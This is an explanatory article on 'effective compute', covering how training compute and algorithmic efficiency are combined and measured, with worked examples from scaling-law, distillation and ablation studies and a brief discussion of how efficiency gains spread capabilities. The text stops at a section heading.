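# Effective compute, and how published efficiency gains spread AI capabilities

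## What effective compute is

Effective compute is a measure that combines the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI system with the efficiency of the training method, meaning how much capability the method gets from each unit of arithmetic. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. It is also relevant to estimating how many developers could build such a system, because a more efficient method lets people with fewer chips match an existing result.

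Most of these systems are large neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by running the network on a large body of data, usually text, checking its predictions, and adjusting the numbers so that the next predictions are slightly better. They repeat this process many times.

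### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

For language models there is a handy estimate, due to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

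C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the network multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

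Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^25, FLOP of training compute. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^18 operations per second would need about 116 days to finish the training.

The estimate is rough because Kaplan and colleagues ignored the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and dropped a term that depends on how much text the model reads at once. Researchers still use the formula, partly because it leaves out details that can distort comparisons between runs. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for example, applies it to every run in place of measured chip time so that differences in software don't affect the comparison. But this kind of count can also leave out computation that a run performs. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares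 optimizers, the rules that update the parameters, using a count that excludes the optimizers' own arithmetic.

Training has two stages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as a process in which a network learns broad general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the result. Developers may train the model further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. A count of training compute should include both stages, but the factor of six suits pre-training better, because reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate the outputs it rewards.

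### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data and training compute. Performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell along smooth curves. If a developer divides the budget well between a bigger model and more data, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by about 11%. These returns are small but regular, and their regularity makes effective compute possible. Someone who knows the curve for a training method can use it to calculate how much compute the method would need to reach a given loss.

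Loss matters mainly as an indicator of what a model can do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, which is a hard metric such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. Performance improves continuously with compute, while a capability may appear abruptly. Capabilities can still be related to compute to some extent. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to success rates on benchmark problems against compute. But a claim about effective compute is most secure when it concerns loss, and becomes less secure the closer it gets to what a model can do for its users.

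### The definition and its two readings

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

E = A × C

The efficiency A compares the training method with a fixed reference method, for which A equals 1 by definition. If the reference method would need four times as much compute to get the same result, A is 4. A run that actually performs 10^25 FLOP with such a method has 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP, which is the compute the reference method would need to match its result.

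An effective FLOP is a little like a price adjusted for inflation, which is meaningless without a stated base year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) carefully specified their baseline. They imagined researchers scaling up 2012 models until they matched 2018 models, and allowed the older methods more compute, parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that".

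*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* shows how to calculate A in practice. For each optimizer, the researchers fitted a curve of loss against compute to seven reference runs. For any further run, they found the compute at which the curve reaches the same loss and divided it by the compute the run used. They did this twice, once with each optimizer's own curve as the reference and once with a single optimizer's curve for all. The same run can have a different value of A under each reference, and both values are correct.

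The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of compute, because some gains grow or shrink as training runs get larger. A single value of A therefore holds only at a given scale.

Suppose again that a method is four times as efficient as the reference. A developer can use it to match a 10^25 FLOP reference run with only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a 75% reduction in compute. Or the developer can use the full 10^25 FLOP and get a model that the reference method could match only with 4 × 10^25. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the second choice lowers the loss by about 7%, so the same improvement looks much larger when measured in compute than in loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways, as falling compute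 at a fixed capability and as rising capability at fixed compute.

An efficiency gain usually both reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability and improves the results a developer can get from a fixed amount of compute. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is an exception because it reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability without extending what the best models can do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. But a developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot use another 10^25 FLOP to distill that model and expect the result to be better than the teacher.

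### Hardware, algorithms and data

The number of FLOP a developer can buy depends on its budget and on the price and speed of chips. The training method then turns those FLOP into capability. Cheaper hardware raises C for a given budget but does not change A.

The cost of training an AI system falls both when methods improve and when computing gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Those figures alone don't show how much of the drop came from better methods. Hernandez and Brown measured a tenfold fall in the operations needed to reach one level of accuracy on ImageNet. They compare this with a public contest that had the same target, in which entrants cut the cost by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The two measurements cover different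 periods, so dividing one by the other won't give the exact contribution of other factors, but the dollar figure also reflects faster chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips' capacity.

Some improvements depend on both hardware and algorithms. Training with less precise numbers, for example, needs chips that can exploit the shorter format and methods that tolerate the rounding. Hernandez and Brown left this gain out of their efficiency figure, and Pilz and colleagues discuss it under hardware.

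Methods improve through better algorithms or better data. Better algorithms include new network designs, better optimizers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Better data comes from filtering out junk, finding a good mixture of sources, or generating synthetic text aimed at the tasks that matter. Either kind of improvement raises A, because it lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

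Growth in A is usually called "algorithmic progress", a term that tends to cover improvements in both algorithms and data. Epoch AI calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer" because most of the gain may have come from data. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and the architectures of models released years apart look too similar to explain the measured gains, but Epoch AI is itself unsure that the numbers support the data explanation. The source of the gains affects how they spread, because a rival can copy an optimizer from the equations in a paper but cannot copy a dataset that its owner keeps private.

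### Where the concept came from

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to measure progress in hardware and algorithms together. They trained a series of image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off modern interest in deep learning. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44. Between 2012 and 2018, compute in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They presented this product as more speculative than the rest of their paper, and thought 25 was probably too low. The 25-fold figure covered only the reduction in compute needed to match AlexNet's result, not the progress that had made the result possible.

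A few months later, Cotra (2020) used the idea in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report tried to forecast when transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive. Cotra estimated how much compute such a system would need with 2020 algorithms, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and then when someone could afford it, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. The compute estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, Cotra said in an interview with Filan (2021). The median forecast was around 2050. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* said that this now seemed too late, mainly because algorithmic progress had been much faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra had spent less time on that part of the model than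 on any other.

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecasting model based on its Direct Approach, which extrapolates a scaling law to the point where a human judge could hardly tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. The approach takes the compute at that point as a rough upper bound on what transformative AI requires. The forecasting model projects "physical FLOP" from spending and hardware, multiplies it by expected efficiency gains to get "effective FLOP", and finds the year in which effective FLOP passes the requirement.

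In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defined effective compute as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, and used it to estimate how abruptly AI capabilities would advance. Davidson guessed that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform a fifth of them. In simulations where AI speeds up research along the way, developers took a median of about three years to achieve that increase.

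Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of compute, possibly vast, would have been enough to build such an AI with 2020 methods, and that better software only reduces that amount. The concept of effective compute depends on this strong assumption whenever the reference method is far from the result in question. Hernandez and Brown noted that comparing a modern method with brute-force search gives an astronomical efficiency factor that may not mean much. The comparison is much more reliable for methods a few years apart, on tasks that both can do.

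### Methods, weights and proliferation

A developer with a more efficient method can publish the method or release the weights of a model trained with it, and the consequences are quite different. Publishing the method means describing things like the network design, the optimizer and the way of preparing data. Readers still need their own chips, data and engineers to train a model. In the notation above, they get a higher A but have to supply C themselves, and they keep the gain for every model they train afterwards. Releasing the weights lets anyone download the trained parameters without paying for the original training, and Pilz and colleagues point out that the release is irreversible. Recipients get one model with its particular capabilities, but they don't necessarily learn how to train a better one. Developers can do either without the other. A company may describe a new optimizer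 in full but offer its models only through a paid online service, or it may release a model's weights and say little about how it trained the model.

Falling compute needs could lead to proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, because the cost of compute is one of the barriers that keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train. If requirements fall about threefold a year, it will take only about 1,000 two years later. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to be the first to encounter capabilities such as designing biological weapons or exploiting software flaws, with others following as costs fall. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which training would move to clusters too small for anyone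 to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governance based on compute would probably become infeasible. However, Pilz and colleagues note that compute is not the only barrier. A large training run is also a hard engineering problem, so access to the chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

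## How to calculate the effective compute of a training run

The calculation takes five steps: choose a reference method, choose a measure of performance, estimate the run's training compute, find the compute-equivalent gain, and multiply the two. The first two choices can change the answer more than a thousandfold. Larsen, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, complains that people who use effective compute often don't specify the date, scale or benchmark they have in mind.

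### Choose the reference method

The reference method includes everything about training except the amount of compute: the network design, the optimizer, the data, and the rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. It also needs a rule for how far the imagined developers may adapt the method to a larger budget. Hernandez and Brown allowed little more than tuning. Davidson's framework allows more adaptation. In the version published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), experts from 2020 get about two to five years to experiment with the extra compute before they design their training run. These experts would get more out of each FLOP and need less compute to match a modern run, so the modern run has less effective compute by this standard than by one that allows only tuning.

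If the description of the reference is too vague, two people can follow it and end up with different training runs. A badly trained reference is harder to spot. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared models from Google's PaLM family with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Google trained all of these models on 780 billion tokens, which was too few for the largest model, which had 540 billion parameters. That model scored lower than it could have with the same compute, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and the prompt look more useful. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a different set of models, they got much smaller gains.

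### Choose the performance measure

The main options are loss and benchmark scores. Loss changes smoothly with compute, which makes it easy to fit a curve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for perplexity, which is loss on a different scale, as the common measure across developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but points out that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

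The choice between loss and benchmarks as the measure matters a great deal for recent models. OpenAI's o1 was its first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It has about the same loss as the older GPT-4o, 0.904, but scores 142.5 on a capability index to GPT-4o's 127, according to Kaplan's figures in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). o1's training method is no more efficient than GPT-4o's when judged by loss, but roughly ten times as efficient when judged by science and maths benchmarks, by an estimate discussed below.

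Losses are also comparable only if they are measured on the same text and in the same unit. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better at predicting the text. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem. Developers could also distort the measure on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have a high loss on ordinary English.

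Benchmark accuracy is closer than loss to what users care about. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple formula relates benchmark accuracy directly to training compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, so accuracy can be predicted without first predicting loss.

But the same improvement can produce very different gains on different benchmarks. Google made a model called Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on carefully cleaned maths and science papers. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and calculated a gain of 5 on a set of school maths problems and 1,700 on a set of competition problems. When Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the gains became 6 and 1.2 million. Davidson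 and colleagues find some of these figures implausible. A gain this large often means that extra compute barely raises the reference model's score, so the line has to be extended very far to reach the new model's score.

### Estimate the training compute

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D is usually good enough for pre-training, and it also works for fine-tuning on existing text. Toolformer, for example, is a 6-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Davidson and colleagues calculate that this used about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the pre-training compute.

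Multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved gives a useful check on the result. Davidson and colleagues did this for the fine-tuning of a model called Orca. The token count gave 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, and 20 chips running for 200 hours at half their peak speed gave 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP. A large gap between the two figures would probably mean that one of the inputs was wrong or that the run included work the formula omits.

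Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues against counting pre-training and post-training FLOP equally, because reasoning training often yields more capability per operation than other kinds of post-training. This is a good reason not to infer capability from C alone. In a calculation of effective compute, though, C only counts operations, and A accounts for differences in how much capability they yield.

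The same gain should not be counted in both C and A. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a developer whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The developer buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and speed drops to 40% of peak until engineers restore it to 60%. The restored speed already adds FLOP to C, so also multiplying A by 1.5 would count the gain twice. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, warns of a related error, in which someone redefines compute to include engineering gains without saying so, and those gains no longer show up. To prevent this, Lu recommends defining compute by one fixed reference computation.

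### Find the compute-equivalent gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* writes the compute-equivalent gain as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to perform as well as the old method does with compute C.

Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain from an improvement at a single scale. They compare the performance of a model trained with compute C by the old method to that of a model trained with the same compute and the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the improved model's performance, and calculate the gain as C′/C.

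With a fitted scaling law, C′ comes from simple algebra. Write the old method's loss as L = L₀ + aC^(−α), where L₀ is the floor, the loss that remains however much compute the developer uses, and a and α are fitted numbers. To reach a given loss L, the old method needs:

C′ = (a / (L − L₀))^(1/α)

Lu points out that the required compute grows rapidly as the target loss approaches the floor. A small α also magnifies errors. If α is 0.05, then 1/α is 20, and overestimating the loss above the floor by 1% makes C′ about 18% too low. An overestimate of 5% makes it 62% too low.

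Without a fitted curve, a comparison with a larger model may still give a lower bound on the gain in effective compute. Toolformer, a model taught to use tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tool use was more than 20-fold on those tasks. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement, so the gain was a factor of about 1.

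Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the typical sizes of these gains. He says companies often find small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. If a single change seems to give a gain of 1,000x, the benchmark or the extrapolation is worth rechecking.

### Why one multiplier is often not enough

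Suppose the loss above the floor is a₁C^(−α₁) for the old method and a₂C^(−α₂) for the new one, with the same floor for both. A developer trains a model with the new method and compute C. Its effective compute E is the amount with which the old method would reach the same loss, so:

a₁E^(−α₁) = a₂C^(−α₂)

E = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁)

If the two exponents are equal, E is proportional to C, so the same multiplier applies at every scale. Otherwise, E is proportional to C^(α₂/α₁), and the multiplier A = E/C is proportional to C^(α₂/α₁ − 1).

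Let α₁ be 0.05 and α₂ be 0.06. Then E grows as C^1.2 and A as C^0.2. If the new method is 10 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP, its advantage grows like this:

| Training compute, new method (FLOP) | Multiplier A | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10 | 10^21 |
| 10^21 | 16 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| 10^22 | 25 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 10^23 | 40 | 4 × 10^24 |

Applying the tenfold gain measured in a small experiment to the 10^23 FLOP run would give 10^24 effective FLOP, a quarter of the right answer. The slopes have to be accurate too. If α₂ were 0.055, the multiplier at 10^23 FLOP would be 20. If it were 0.04, the new method's advantage would shrink as runs got larger and disappear at 10^25 FLOP.

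Real slopes can differ more than they do in this example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, an older network design, and 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. With those exponents, A rises about 15-fold each time the Transformer's compute increases 1,000-fold.

Davidson and colleagues note that the extra compute the old method would need and the compute the new method saves are the same factor only if the gain doesn't vary with scale. In the example, where the slopes differ, a 10^23 FLOP run of the new method matches a 4 × 10^24 FLOP run of the old one, which uses 40 times the compute. But the new method needs about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP to match a 10^23 FLOP run of the old one, a saving of only 22-fold. Since f(C) takes the old method's compute as its input, f(10^23) is 22 and f(4 × 10^24) is 40.

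### Multiply, and state the reference

The last step is to multiply A by C. For the 10^23 FLOP run in the table above, this gives 4 × 10^24 effective FLOP. If a developer has made several improvements, A should be measured for all of them together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplying the separate gains from a set of changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

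An effective compute figure means little unless the reference method is stated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, as twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any scale. Compared with LSTMs, the paper extrapolates a gain of about 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023. A mixture-of-experts training run of that size therefore has 2.6 × 10^22 effective FLOP relative to ordinary Transformers and about 4.4 × 10^25 relative to LSTMs.

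The choice of reference also affects whether efficiency seems to be growing. If developers train the same kind of model with more compute each year, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the gap between them widens with scale, but it doesn't rise at all compared with ordinary Transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the comparison with LSTMs as very confusing, since it can show years of algorithmic progress when nobody improved an algorithm. A recent reference is usually better for predicting what other developers could do next, because those who already use Transformers can't gain anything by switching to them.

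### Distillation

Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took about 10 times as much compute to train as Orca, with a plausible range of 4 to 24 times because OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute. Multiplying Orca's 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP by the estimated gain of 10 gives about 8 × 10^23 effective FLOP.

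This calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teachers. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 240 times Orca's. Adding it to C would reduce the multiplier from 10 to about 0.04. The higher multiplier is useful for a developer who can already get answers from GPT-4 and needs only the student's compute, and the lower one for a developer who has no teacher and needs compute for both. Epoch AI notes that people usually count only the student's compute, so the omitted compute looks like a big efficiency gain.

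The multiplier also applies only over a limited range, because a student model needs a better model to learn from. Unless there is other evidence that a student can surpass its teacher, it is safer to assume that the multiplier stops applying once the student reaches the teacher's level.

### Post-training and compute spent in use

Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements that developers can make after the initial training. Some involve more training, but others only change the prompt, give the model tools, or choose among several answers. Most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute. These are some of their estimates:

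| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (use of tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Best of 100 answers, picked by a trained checker | Over 26 on one maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
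| Orca (learning from a teacher) | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (learning from human examples and ratings) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

They ran no experiments and relied on published results, whose authors may have picked benchmarks that favoured their methods. The largest figure, for InstructGPT, is also the most favourable to its method, because it comes from the human preferences that the training was designed to satisfy. A different test might well give a far lower gain, and on many language benchmarks there was none.

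*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) applies the same idea to early reasoning models. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9-fold. A similar comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude gave gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

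The estimate is rough because there were few data points and Ho and Berg had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. Their curve also ignores other improvements between successive GPT models, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. About 10% of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

Reasoning models also do better partly because they use more compute to answer each question. In the Claude comparison, Ho and Berg attributed about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. Since the two effects multiply, each would be roughly threefold if the total gain is tenfold. With longer thinking, the model produced 10 to 20 times as much output.

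The same trained model can therefore have different amounts of effective compute depending on how people use it. Davidson and colleagues give an example from AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and submits a few of them. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat one with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. So a figure for effective compute should come with a fixed compute budget per question, chosen to suit the purpose. Someone who needs a dangerous answer once can easily use 200 times the normal compute to get it, but a company that serves millions of users may not be able to use that much for every question.

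### Abilities the reference method may never reach

If the old method stops improving before it matches the new method's performance, no amount of compute will close the gap, so C′ doesn't exist and f(C) is undefined. Davidson and colleagues met this problem with programs that let a language model act as an agent, for instance to play Minecraft or plan and run chemistry experiments. A language model alone can't do these tasks, so they didn't estimate a gain for many of these programs and suggested comparing one agent design with another instead.

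An almost flat curve is more misleading, because you can still calculate a number from it. Larsen imagines that LSTMs stop improving on some measure at very large scales. Switching to Transformers could then look like a millionfold gain in effective compute even if the actual difference in capability was small. The hypothetical larger run may also be impossible in practice. Ho and Berg note that there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025, and that synthetic data would probably change the scaling curve.

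Forecasters can allow for this possibility. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Cotra's forecast left some probability that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

A new paradigm could make the unit meaningless. Suppose someone invents a kind of AI for which doubling the compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. In the notation above, α₂/α₁ would be about 10, so using ten times the compute would raise effective compute ten-billion-fold by the old reference and only tenfold by the new one. The larger number would be useless for planning. The new systems might also be better at some things and worse at others, which no single multiplier can describe. Larsen's example is a system that reasons better but recalls fewer facts. Larsen would rather drop effective compute in most cases and talk about benchmark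 scores directly.

Most practical comparisons of effective compute cover only a few years. Over that span the scaling curves are close together, developers have trained real models near the scale in question, and the reference can change when a new paradigm arrives. A multiplier with a stated reference, measure and scale is useful for estimating how much compute another developer would need to match a model. Benchmark scores don't show this, though they describe more clearly what the model can do.

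## How to measure an efficiency gain by experiment

The most direct way to measure a compute-equivalent gain is to train one model with the old method and another with the new one until they perform equally well, then compare how much compute each used. This gives the gain at one level of performance, but it doesn't show which parts of the new method produced the gain or whether a larger run would get the same gain. To identify the parts that matter, researchers use ablation: they remove one component at a time and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same performance. To see how the gain changes with scale, they train models of many sizes with both methods and compare the scaling curves.

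### Training to a fixed level of performance

Hernandez and Brown used the direct method to get their 44-fold figure for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. For each later network, they multiplied the FLOP needed to process one training picture by the number of pictures in the dataset and the number of passes through the dataset the network needed to match AlexNet. They mostly ran public versions of the networks with the recommended settings and did very little tuning.

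Counting compute this way shows how much of each network's gain came from needing fewer passes and how much from changing the number of operations per pass. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, which gives the factor of 44. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes but about 2.6 times as many operations per pass, so its gain was only a factor of about 4.3.

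The result was sensitive to details of the training runs. AlexNet took 90 passes to reach its final accuracy but was at 78.8% after 62. If its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, mattered even more. With the recommended schedule, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet just after the learning rate dropped sharply. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out the drops, which often increased the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing the networks' final accuracy. They also shrank ResNet-50, a network designed for higher accuracy, to suit the target, which made it 2.1 times as efficient.

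The measured gain also depends on the task. In machine translation, the Transformer matched a model from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, so the 44-fold figure is weak evidence about other tasks. The experiment also did not establish which ideas produced the 44-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown ran a few ablations but relied mainly on indirect evidence, and they warned that separate gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

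### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested how efficiency gains combine in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or different one. They tried several learning rates for each variant and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant reached. The figures below are from a later revision of the paper.

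| Component | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|
| Normalization (keeping values in a stable range) before each layer, not after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer, not plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions, not sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function, not GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule, not earlier ones | Under 1.05 |

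They then built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains from these four changes predicts that the modern Transformer should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. The same four changes explain nearly all of the shortfall mentioned earlier, in which the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of the predicted 21.7. The prediction of 21.7 is the product of 3.55 and a gain of about 6 for moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and replacing 3.55 with the measured 1.33 gives about 8.

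Removing one component from a finished design can reduce performance by more than the component itself contributed to progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to replacing a modern car's engine with one from a Model T. The old engine would probably work worse there than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit, so this test would give the modern engine too much credit.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training curves instead, they got 2.7 and 5.9, and a gain of 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

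*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) added components to a plain model and found that their combined gain was only slightly smaller than the product of their separate gains. The experiment trained versions of nanoGPT, a small public reimplementation of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and recorded how many steps each modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. In the smaller model, layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84, rotary encoding 1.87 and FlashAttention, a faster way of running the same calculation, 1.06. The product of these gains is 3.65, and the three changes together gave 3.48. In the larger model, the product was 1.92 and the combined gain 1.80. Adding parts to a plain model avoids the mismatch in the car analogy, which may be why the two experiments disagree. Neither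 result justifies multiplying gains from different papers without testing the combination.

### Comparing scaling curves

Sanderson and colleagues classify their three improvements as compute-independent, meaning that they help at any scale. But the combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. They also tested two simplified forms of attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to each other. These made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, but had gains close to 1 in the larger model, at 0.93 and 0.96. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that these methods need scale to work well. However, the larger models with simplified attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified one, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. This makes the reported gains hard to interpret. Two model sizes so close together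 are also a weak test of whether a gain depends on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues used a wider range, training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs and used the results to set the learning rate for the full runs. They then subtracted the loss floor, which they put at 1.9, and fitted a power law to the lowest losses at each level of compute.

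The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grows with compute, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. At compute levels typical of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the fitted curves give a gain of about 77-fold.

Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer from published translation results, without training any models for the comparison. In one of those results, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as an older model trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that they use different tasks and baselines.

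The modern and Retro Transformers have such similar slopes that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant, which is reasonable over the range of compute they tested. But if the small difference in slope persisted over a millionfold increase in compute, it would nearly double the gain.

### The gain from Chinchilla scaling

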